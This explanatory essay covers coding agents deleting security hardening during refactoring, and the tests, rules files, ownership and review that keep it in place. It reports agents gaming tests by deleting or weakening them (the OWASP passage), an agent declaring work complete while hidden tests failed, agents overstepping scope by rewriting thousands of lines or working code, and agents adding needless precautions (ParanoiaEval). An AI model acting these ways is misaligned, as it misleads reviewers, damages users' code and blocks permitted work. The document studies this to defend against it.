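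Chen and colleagues conclude that the Semgrep gate made latent degradation worse. They suggest that the model took a clean scan as a sign of safety and attempted larger changes. The evidence that the gate had this effect is weak. They don't report how many chains they ran per method, but the Semgrep results are consistent with 96, the number they ran per model in the main experiment. If so, 20 chains degraded with the gate and 12 without it. If the gate had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear 12% to 18% of the time, depending on the statistical test. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 300 chains per method.

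Two other results count against the explanation. The model added and deleted slightly fewer lines with the Semgrep gate than with no gate (71,348 against 71,998), so it did not make larger changes. The gate that combined tests with Semgrep did no worse than no gate, which would be odd if each check encouraged carelessness. The gap between 12 and 22 chains for the test gate is closer to convincing, but chance would still produce it 6% to 9% of the time. It is safer to conclude that neither gate visibly reduced latent degradation than that either increased it.

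The result for code anchors is stronger. With 96 chains, a gap as large as 2 versus 12 would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. However, all the latent rates would fit 48 chains equally well, and chance could more easily explain the resulting gap of 1 versus 6.

The latent rates also depend on a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5. If it missed an old weakness on its first reading but detected it on its second, the chain would count as degraded although nothing had changed. Chen and colleagues confirmed the example cases by hand and advise treating the rates as a trend. They also caution that results from such small files may not apply to large projects.

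### How code anchors work

A code anchor is a record of a piece of protective code that later revisions have to keep. Before each round, the system by Chen and colleagues searches the program for such code in several ways:

- It looks for function names that suggest protection, such as those beginning with `validate_`, `sanitize_` or `auth`.
- It starts from operations that are dangerous with hostile input, such as running a database command or opening a file, and traces the data back to the user. It marks any function on the way that can reject the input.
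- It looks for typical defensive code, such as a line that raises a permission error.
- It applies general rules for each kind of program, for example that every database query must be parameterized.

After the model revises the program, the gate checks that each anchor is still there. If a critical anchor is missing, the gate rejects the revision. If an anchor of the next priority is missing, the model has to try again, and if any other anchor is missing, the gate only gives a warning. In the earlier example, the search would have marked `validate_user_input` because of its name, and the gate would have rejected the simplified version.

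A model can still restructure a protected function by requesting to move the anchor, provided that the new code covers the same inputs and meets the same security rules. After a rejection, the system also writes a short lesson for later rounds, for example to avoid deleting functions whose names contain "validate".

With all this checking, the full system completed 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 100% when there was no gate. Without the lessons from earlier rejections, it completed 66%. A team would have to decide whether losing almost a quarter of the revisions is acceptable, though some of the rejected ones were presumably harmful.

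The anchors would probably miss most of the protections in the login handler. The search could find the rate limit check on line 5 by tracing the data, because the check comes between the user's request and a database lookup and can refuse the request. But the bcrypt cost, the dummy hash, the wipe and the `no-store` header are not between an attacker's input and a dangerous operation, so somebody would have to write a rule for each.

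### Why passing tests does not show equivalence

Tests can miss changes even in a program's ordinary outputs. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to make short Python programs faster or simpler. The prompts told the models to return the original program if they could not change it safely. Dristi and Dwyer then ran the old and new versions of each program on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, a method called differential fuzzing, and counted the versions as different if even one output did not match.

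Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and finished in time, 933 gave a different output from the original code at least once. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, and requests to simplify code led to faulty rewrites about as often as requests to speed it up. The existing tests passed for 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or about one in five.

Having more tests did not clearly help catch faulty rewrites. One of the three problem collections had about 21 tests per problem and another had three, but the larger test suites missed a slightly higher share of the faulty rewrites (22.4% against 21.7%). Dristi and Dwyer think many of the extra tests may follow the same path through the program. The problems in the collection with more tests were also harder, which may account for some of the difference.

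The models are old and the problems are small exercises, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents break real software. The result about tests depends less on the model, because a test suite with three inputs will miss many errors whether a person or a model made them.

In the login handler, differential fuzzing could reveal a missing rate limit or `no-store` header, but not a missing memory wipe, a missing dummy hash or a lower bcrypt work factor for new accounts. Trying more inputs would not help, because those differences are in the server's memory, response times and stored hashes.

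### What agents report about their speedups

A reviewer can still stop a harmful optimization if its description mentions what the program loses. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 2,260 pull requests that aimed to improve performance in public projects, half by coding agents and half by people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to June 2026, so some come from much newer agents than those in the experiments with repeated revisions.

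Agents gave some evidence that the change worked in 82.3% of their pull requests, and people did so in 80.6% of theirs. Over the whole period, agents relied more than people on reasoning about the code and less on measurements, but by spring 2026 they used benchmarks as often as people did. In both groups, only about half of the pull requests with evidence included a performance figure.

Side effects were reported less often. Caching usually makes a program faster by using more memory, as most programmers know. Peng and colleagues found 96 changes that added caching or similar buffering and had a reported gain in speed or throughput, or a reported drop in data traffic. Higher memory use was also reported for only 17 of them, and the share was nearly the same for agents and people. Some of the other changes may have used too little extra memory to mention, and 12 were reported to have improved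 memory use.

The study did not look at security, and none of its nine types of performance figure measures it. But if agents often leave out the best-known drawback of caching, they seem unlikely to mention that a cache might show one user another user's page. People often left it out too, so having humans write the optimizations would not solve the problem.

One group of changes in the study removed redundant calculations, dead code and duplicated work. An agent would probably describe deleting the dummy hash in the same terms. Only 37.8% of the agents' changes in this group came with both evidence and a performance figure. For the rest, reviewers had no reported figure for the speed gained, so they could not weigh it against a possible loss of protection.

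### Evidence that agents preserve too much

Several findings suggest that agents refactor code less readily than the experiments with repeated revisions imply. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents resolve 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. None was mainly a request for refactoring, so any refactoring was probably the agent's choice. Three agent systems, each running 12 models, produced 3,691 usable patches. Of these, 791 (21.43%) contained refactoring, compared with 47 of the 128 patches (36.72%) that human developers had written for the same problems. The human patches also contained more refactorings on average, at 1.75 per patch compared with 0.66 for the agents.

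This is good evidence that the agents of 2024 and 2025 did not restructure everything they touched, but weaker evidence that they left protections alone. The study used a tool that detects structural changes such as extracted variables, added parameters and moved classes, so a patch that only deleted a wipe would probably have counted as containing no refactoring. The agents were also fixing bugs, whereas a tool like Anthropic's Code Simplifier is explicitly meant to clean up code.

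Averages can also hide extreme cases. In one project outside the benchmark, the agent was asked in a report to remove three lines of dead code, and it changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. A deleted protection would be very hard to notice in a change of that size.

Some developers have the opposite complaint. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, a post on the developer blog Perhaps worth considering, argues that agents assume all existing code is there for a reason. The title refers to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there. An agent usually can't find out because it has no memory of earlier sessions, so it preserves every restriction it finds, including some that another agent added by chance the day before. This is one person's experience, but an agent with this habit would be more likely to keep line 13 of the login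 handler.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related form of caution in much newer models. It used 200 pairs of programming tasks. The two versions in each pair differed by a single fact that made some precaution unnecessary, such as the project already having an automatic system that runs all the tests, or the user saying that a decision to delete something is final. Eight models completed 9,600 runs in Claude Code and Codex.

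Even when the task included the fact, agents took the unnecessary precaution in 11.2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.7% with Claude Opus 5. The other six models fell between 17% and 26%. Twenty developers rated a sample of successful runs. Runs with unneeded precautions averaged 2.58 points out of 5, and the others averaged 3.85. The developers would have accepted 38% of the first group without changes and 78% of the second.

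When a user stated how much checking was enough, the share of runs with excessive checking fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. It fell only from 39.2% to 30.2% when the task showed that a problem could not occur at all, which an agent often had to work out from the project's files. The reason for a hardening measure is also more often in the project's files than in the user's request, so agents that overlook evidence that a precaution is unnecessary may overlook this reason too.

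Luo and colleagues measured precautions that agents added or repeated. They did not test whether agents keep the ones already in a program. An agent that adds precautions may still remove existing ones. For example, it might write three new input checks and delete a wipe in the same edit because it recognizes the checks as security code but mistakes the wipe for wasted work.

To find the cause of this excess caution, some of the same researchers tested four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*). When the instructions did not say how much to test, the agents did more than necessary in 64% to 98% of runs. Mostly, they reran tests or ran far more of them than the task required. In nearly all of these runs, the first unnecessary step did not change the project's code, so this kind of caution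 does little to preserve hardening.

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when the finished program passes its tests. The researchers explain their results by showing mathematically that this reward teaches the model nothing at points where every option leads to a pass, such as when the agent has to choose between submitting its work and running the tests again. They call such a point a silent fork.

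The same reasoning can be applied to hardening, although the paper does not do so. If the reward depends only on the login tests, an agent has no reason to keep line 13 rather than delete it. If the developers also reward faster or shorter programs, the training will favour deletion. Training against excess caution could have a similar effect if it does not distinguish pointless checks from protections whose purpose is unstated. The method that Luo, Liu and their co-authors propose partly allows for this by also teaching the model not to skip required checks, but the instructions or the task must make clear which checks are required.

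Agents also do useful security work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among 33,596 that agents submitted to popular projects up to the third quarter of 2025. Of these, 755 involved tests, 595 error handling and 434 input validation.

The researchers found these pull requests by searching titles and descriptions for security terms and checking the results by hand. The search could easily have missed a change that removed a protection under a title like "clean up login code". Such a change might also get less attention. Accepted security-related pull requests took a median of 3.92 hours to merge, compared with about seven minutes for the others.

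### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether coding agents keep wipes, constant-time code or compiler barriers. Neither Shukla and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report separate results for hash costs, delays or caching headers. The experiments in which agents built login pages without rate limits don't show whether agents remove working limits, because there were none to remove.

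*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) comes closer by placing agents in projects whose instruction files describe the code as "internal high-performance infrastructure" and ask for concise code, without mentioning security. But it judges the result by whether an input that once exposed a memory error still does, so code with a missing memory wipe would pass.

The experiments that recorded lost protections used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be better at recognizing what a dummy hash is for. They may also be better at proving that nothing uses its result, and more willing to delete it for that reason. The results on excess caution don't settle whether newer models remove protections less often, because Claude Opus 5 took unnecessary precautions far more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so slightly less often than the older GPT-5.5.

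Researchers could adapt the paired tasks from *ParanoiaEval* to test this directly. They could give an agent two copies of a program that wipes a buffer, identical except that the buffer holds a password in the first and public text in the second, and ask it to make both faster. The agent should keep the wipe in the first copy and could safely delete it in the second. Deleting both wipes would remove a real protection, while keeping both would show the excess caution that developers complain about. The same design would work for a hash that protects either passwords or long random codes, and for a page that contains either account details or public text.

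## Ways to keep the protection in place

A team can explain its hardening to the agent, test for it, move it out of the code the agent edits, or require a person to approve its removal. Each remedy prevents a different mistake, and most take little enough effort that a team can combine them.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear name and comment | An agent mistaking the line for waste | Somebody has to keep the comment accurate |
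| Protection test | An edit that removes the line while every test passes | Writing the test, and updating it after legitimate changes |
| Moving the protection elsewhere | Edits to the login code that weaken it | Another component that can change or fail |
| Rules file | Removals by agents that follow the rule | Longer and dearer runs, and rules that conflict or go out of date |
| Required review | Removals that no informed person has approved | Reviewers' time |

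### Names and comments

In the login handler, the name `fill_with_zeros` on line 15 describes an operation, so an agent may swap in a faster way to fill memory. A name such as `erase_secret` makes the purpose clear at every call. A team could also move the dummy hash on line 13 into a function called `hide_missing_account`.

*Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) tested whether agents could move the shared logic of two classes into a common parent while preserving every difference. Accuracy fell as the classes grew. The agents seemed to rely too heavily on names and had trouble separating out single-line differences. An agent faces the same kind of task when it merges two login handlers, only one of which wipes the password. Reliance on names also makes misleading names, such as Tarsnap's `insecure_memzero`, dangerous.

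A comment has room for the reason. Here is a poor comment for line 13:

```
bcrypt_verify(password, DUMMY_HASH)  # dummy check, result not used
```

And a better one:

```
# SECURITY: attackers time failed logins to learn which usernames exist.
# Without this hash, the server rejects unknown names about 0.25 s sooner.
bcrypt_verify(password, DUMMY_HASH)
```

Only the second comment names the attack and what fails without the hash.

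Comments change what models produce. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-Coder whose training data had no comments reproduced the correct fix exactly in 7.90% of cases when the faulty code had comments, and in 5.57% when it did not. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), researchers attached one model's comments to the start of another model's code, and the comments helped only when their content was correct.

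Specific wording also seems to work better than general warnings. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, had three coding agents write Python code for tasks that invite a known type of vulnerability, with security guidance of varying detail in the prompt:

| Guidance | Runs that produced working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
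| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for this class of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for the task itself | 6.9% |

Only the last two rows differ from the first by more than chance could easily explain. A comment such as "important for security" resembles the one-line reminder, while a comment that names the specific attack the line guards against is closer to the last row. The comparison is indirect because the agents were writing new code and the guidance was in the prompt. The agents in these experiments were never asked to clean up commented security code, so the results don't show how many deletions a good comment prevents.

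### Tests that fail when the protection goes

A comment works only if the agent reads it and acts on it. A protection test is a test written to fail when someone removes or weakens a particular piece of hardening, whatever their reason. The login handler needs five:

| Line | What the test does | What would make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| 1, bcrypt cost | Creates an account with the live settings, reads the cost from the stored hash and requires at least 12 | Loading the test settings, which use a lower cost |
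| 5, rate limit | Uses up the allowed attempts, then expects the server to refuse the next one | Clearing the counter between attempts |
| 13, dummy hash | Counts hashing calls for a known and an unknown user and expects the same number | Trying only users who exist |
| 15, wipe | Looks for the wipe in the compiled release build | Checking an unoptimized build |
| 19, `no-store` | Fetches the account page as two users through the same cache, and checks the header | Connecting to the server directly, without the cache |

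The last test must both fetch the page as two users and check that the header still contains `no-store`. Fetching the page reveals a shared cache that serves one user's page to the other, but it doesn't reveal a copy left on one user's disk.

In C, the test for the wipe has to examine the machine code that users will run, built with the same compiler and options. zeroize-audit does a similar check at an earlier stage of compilation. A test that keeps a reference to the buffer and checks that it contains only zeros after the login can pass even if the live program never wipes it. The test's own read can make the compiler keep the write, while the compiler removes it from the live program, which never reads the buffer again. This simpler test does work in languages where the compiler leaves such writes alone. The machine-code test will sometimes fail after a harmless compiler upgrade, so it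 takes more work to maintain than the other four.

The rate limit test below assumes a limit of five attempts a minute for each account:

```
1  function test_limit_follows_the_account():
2      create_user("alice", "right-password")
3      stop_the_clock()
4      repeat 5 times:
5          reply = new_session().login("alice", "wrong")
6          assert reply.status == 401
7      reply = new_session().login("alice", "right-password")
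8      assert reply.status == 429
```

Each attempt uses a new session, so the test would catch Microsoft's mistake of giving every session its own limit. Line 3 stops the clock so that a slow test machine does not give the attacker extra attempts. The last attempt uses the right password because an attacker can still guess passwords if the server accepts a correct one after the limit is reached.

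The test for the dummy hash records the calls to the hashing function:

```
1  function test_unknown_user_costs_one_hash():
2      create_user("alice", "right-password")
3      calls = record_calls_to(bcrypt_verify)
4
5      login("alice", "wrong")
6      known = calls.take_all()
7      login("nobody", "wrong")
8      unknown = calls.take_all()
9
10     assert count(known) == 1 and count(unknown) == 1
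11     assert cost_of(known[0].hash) == cost_of(unknown[0].hash)
```

Line 11 checks that both hashes have the same cost. Without it, the test would still pass if somebody gave the dummy hash a cost of 4, which would bring back the timing leak.

A test that counts hash calls gives the same result on every run, whereas measured times change with the load on the machine. A timing test also needs the full work factor. A missing hash is obvious at a work factor of 12, but at 4 a hash takes only about 1 millisecond, and ordinary variation in a database lookup could hide the difference. Developers soon lose patience with a test that fails at random, and an agent told to fix it may widen the allowed time gap until the test no longer detects a missing hash.

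Counting doesn't detect any other source of delay, such as an extra database query for users who exist. A team can occasionally measure real response times outside the test suite, as Django's developers did when they fixed their timing leak.

Whoever writes a protection test should delete the protected line once and confirm that the test fails. Otherwise it may be checking something else.

### Stopping the agent from changing the test

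An agent that deletes line 13 and sees a test fail may decide that the test is out of date. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that agents get test suites to pass by deleting failing tests, weakening their checks, or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. It recommends that people write the tests for authentication and cryptography by hand, and that the build server flag deleted tests and any drop in the number of checks.

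The simplest barrier is to require a specific person's approval for changes to the protection tests. On GitHub, a team can put these tests in one folder and use a file called `CODEOWNERS` to assign a reviewer who knows the attacks. GitHub blocks a merge without that person's approval only if the branch's settings require it. The `CODEOWNERS` file needs an owner too, or a routine cleanup could remove the entry, and the tests could then be changed without the reviewer's approval.

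A stricter method is to prevent the agent from editing the tests. In *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, each task lists the files an agent may change. After the agent's code runs, the system checks that the protected files and version history are intact, and reverses the step if they are not. A software team can get much the same effect by having the build server run its own copy of the protection tests. The drawback is that when the team makes a legitimate change, such as raising the login limit from five to ten, the agent can change the setting but a person has to update the test.

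Some coding agents have built-in enforcement. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes a planning mode in Mistral Vibe in which the agent can write only to a plan file. Hermes has a guard that stops the agent from finishing after a code change until it produces new evidence that it has checked its work. This guard provides less protection if the agent chooses which tests to run, since the *Simplify Code* skill for Hermes runs only the tests for the files it touched.

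Giving agents more reasoning time does not replace these barriers. In the experiments in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents kept editing code that needed no further change, and those with higher reasoning effort rolled back and rebuilt more features.

### Moving the protection out of the code

A gateway in front of the application can refuse excess login requests before they arrive, and an agent simplifying the login handler can't delete a rate limit kept in the gateway. The gateway also covers login pages that an agent builds later without a limit. But many gateways count requests only by network address, so the application still needs a limit per account, with a comment explaining that the two limits stop different attacks. A gateway also doesn't limit requests that reach the application by another route.

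The application can use the library's default bcrypt cost instead of setting its own on line 1. An agent then has no number in the application to lower, and the cost rises when the library's developers raise the default, as PHP's did in version 8.4. However, an old version of the library keeps its old default, and an agent that finds logins slower after an upgrade can still add a setting that overrides the new one. The protection test for the stored hash covers both cases because it checks the hash itself, regardless of where the cost was set.

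A type that wipes itself, such as Rust's `Zeroizing` wrapper, removes the need for the explicit wipe on line 15. This is safest when the functions that handle passwords accept only that type. The compiler then reports an error if an agent replaces the wrapper with an ordinary array, whereas deleting an explicit wipe causes no error. The protection still fails if the agent copies the secret into an ordinary string.

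A build setting such as MCUboot's protects every file at once, but it is easy to lose without anyone noticing. A developer can add a line to the source that stops the build with an explanatory error message if the setting is missing.

A shared function also helps because agents imitate the code around them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, had four agents add an endpoint to a small web application and varied the style of the existing code. When the three files for the same kind of resource all used an unusual style, the agents adopted it in 96% of runs, compared with 4% when only the three files for a different resource used it. The styles were harmless choices, such as whether to send an identifier as a number or as text. If agents treat hardening the same way, whether a new login page includes the protection will probably depend on if the most closely related files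 have it.

### What rules files change

A rules file is a text file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. A team could add a rule like this one:

```
Do not remove or weaken code marked SECURITY, even if it looks
redundant or slow. If a task seems to require it, leave the code
unchanged and explain the conflict in your summary.
```

Agents do act on instruction files such as AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that agents used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. The files did not significantly improve the share of tasks solved, and they raised the cost by about 20%. They recommend limiting the files to requirements an agent can't learn elsewhere in the project. The need to keep an unexplained protection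 fits that description well, although the study did not test security.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a written rule that conflicted with the existing code. When the task included the rule and a statement that it took priority, agents produced working code in the requested style in 59 of 60 runs. They did so in 38 of 60 runs with only a code example, and in none without guidance. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 of 120.

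Agents may follow a rule against tidying less often than other rules, because it opposes what they would otherwise do. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve models separately on rules of this kind. Every model followed them less often than rules in general, at rates between 66.1% and 78.6%. If the highest of these rates applied to a rule protecting line 13, and each cleanup were independent, the line would survive five cleanups only 30% of the time (0.786^5). The real figure could be higher or lower, but a rule that agents follow in most sessions can still be broken at some point during a project.

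Huang and colleagues also ran a small pilot on conflicting instructions, in which agents tended overall to follow rules in project files over those in skill descriptions. A rule in `AGENTS.md` may therefore hold against a cleanup skill that recommends removing redundant work. However, in an experiment summarized in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), agents followed rules less as they wrote more code in one session.

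Rules can also make agents' code worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word rules file for small web applications. The agents' code contained no real bugs of the types Dhuri looked for, even without the file, so the file had none to prevent. But with the file, the share of hidden tests that passed fell from 98.2% to 90.9%, almost entirely because one agent, Codex CLI, had its pass rate fall from 99.0% to 67.7%.

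The failures came from two conflicting rules. One required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. The other required an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognize a repeated request, on any request a client might repeat. Codex CLI added this requirement to pages whose tasks had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they sent no key. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the work complete while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Under a neutral file of about the same length, it passed all the hidden tests. A broad rule such as "protect every login against guessing" could cause the same problem, so a rule should name the functions or the marker it covers.

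Old rules cause a different problem, because agents tend to follow them even when the code does something else. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on 40 purpose-built projects in which the rules file asked for one convention and the code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

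If a project has moved from `memset` to `memset_explicit` but its rules file still specifies `memset`, an agent that rewrites the memory wipes to match the file would remove the protection, and no ordinary test would fail. Xu and Wu found that one sentence in the user's own instructions, giving existing code priority over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But if the rules file is right and the existing code still uses plain `memset`, that sentence could lead the agent to keep copying `memset`, so a team that adopts it should exempt its security rules from that priority.

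### PRECEPT

Correcting an agent once does little to prevent the same mistake later. In 14 sequences of tasks, Guo and colleagues showed agents the security tests their new code had failed, and the agents fixed the code 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they introduced the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, about as often as agents that had never seen the failure. No agent saved the lesson without prompting. When the researchers asked for a note, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases, but 13 of the notes were specific to the functions or fields of the task just finished.

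PRECEPT, the system they built in response, maintains a library of security principles that the agent reads before every task. The system runs the agent on training tasks and traces each failure to a principle that was missing, unread or misapplied. It then rewrites the principle to cover a class of code, stating where it applies and what must remain allowed. It keeps a revision only if, in new runs, the agent's code is more secure and still works about as often.

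With PRECEPT, vulnerabilities recurred in 11.5% of runs, compared with 15.0% when agents carried forward their own notes. On new kinds of task in one benchmark, between 97.1% and 98.5% of the agents' working code was secure, up from between 79.7% and 81.9%.

These results concern vulnerabilities in new code. The system learns only from failures that a security test detects, so it could not learn to keep a wipe if no test fails when the wipe is removed. A team with protection tests could apply the same idea by hand. If an agent deletes the dummy hash and the test catches it, the team can add a rule for that class of code, such as "before deleting a call whose result is unused, check whether outsiders could notice the change in response time".

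### Reviewing deletions

Reviewers tend to look hardest at the lines an agent has added. To draw their attention to deletions, the build server can search each pull request for deleted lines that contain the `SECURITY` marker or a call to a function such as `erase_secret` or `rate_limit_allows`. It can also flag changes to the bcrypt cost, caching headers and compiler options. The owner of the affected protection then has to approve the pull request. This check resembles the code anchors tested by Chen and colleagues, but it is simpler and a person makes the decision.

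OWASP advises reviewers to read every file in an agent's pull request instead of trusting the description, because agents often change files outside the requested task. For a flagged deletion, the reviewer should ask which attack the line stopped and what stops that attack now, since knowing that the line's result was unused doesn't answer either question.

The search raises false alarms whenever code moves from one file to another. It also misses protections that nobody has marked. A short list of functions and settings the team has agreed on is therefore more useful than a search for every word related to security.

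### When a protection has outlived its purpose

A fair objection to these measures is that they will preserve code nobody needs. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026), which proposes a method for deleting redundant AI-written code, describes guards that repeat what later code already ensures and temporary fallbacks that outlast the systems they were written for. Such code also makes agents less efficient. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) compared pairs of projects that behaved the same but differed in tidiness. Claude Code solved as many tasks in the messier versions, but in the cleaner ones it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

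That saving is modest compared with the harm from a leaked password, and five marked lines in a login handler account for very little of the saving. The objection is stronger for older projects, which may have hundreds of marked lines whose authors have left.

When people don't record the reasons for instructions, the instructions can pile up and then be deleted in bulk, as rules files for coding agents show. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and only 0.9% of instructions came with a reason. About two thirds of the instructions that were removed went in commits that deleted at least three quarters of the file. The same could happen to protections without recorded reasons if people are afraid to touch them until somebody removes them all.

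Chakrabarti then had AI models maintain instruction files over 51 rounds. Without comments, the files ended up about three times as long as the original instructions. When the models recorded why they had added each instruction, the files ended up 1.4% longer than the originals and worked equally well. In a further test, nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the models wrote their reasons as free text instead of filling in fixed fields. These tests used instructions rather than code, but the result suggests that recording a reason makes deletion easier as well as safer.

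A protection's comment can therefore have fixed fields too:

```
# SECURITY: hides which usernames exist
# Reason:      attackers time failed logins to find real accounts
# Owner:       accounts team
# Remove when: usernames are public, or password logins are off
# Test:        test_unknown_user_costs_one_hash
```

The owner should be a team or a role, because individuals leave. The condition should be something that a person or an agent can check. A date is useful as a reminder to look again, but an attack does not stop working on a date. For the login handler, suitable conditions might be:

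| Protection | Condition for removing or changing it |
|---|---|
| bcrypt cost of 12 | A stronger scheme replaces bcrypt, or the owner accepts a lower cost after measurements on the live server |
| Rate limit | Another component limits attempts per account, and the protection test passes against it |
| Dummy hash | The site publishes its usernames, or password logins are off |
| Wipe | The password's type erases itself in the compiled program |
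| `no-store` header | The page no longer contains personal data |

An agent can report that a condition for removal seems to hold and give its evidence. Chakrabarti warns that automatic deletion based on recorded reasons will remove some instructions that are still needed, and recommends keeping a person involved and excluding anything relevant to safety. Deleting hardening should therefore require the owner's approval. A separate commit should then remove the protection, its comment and its test, so that the team can restore all three at once if the condition turns out to be wrong.
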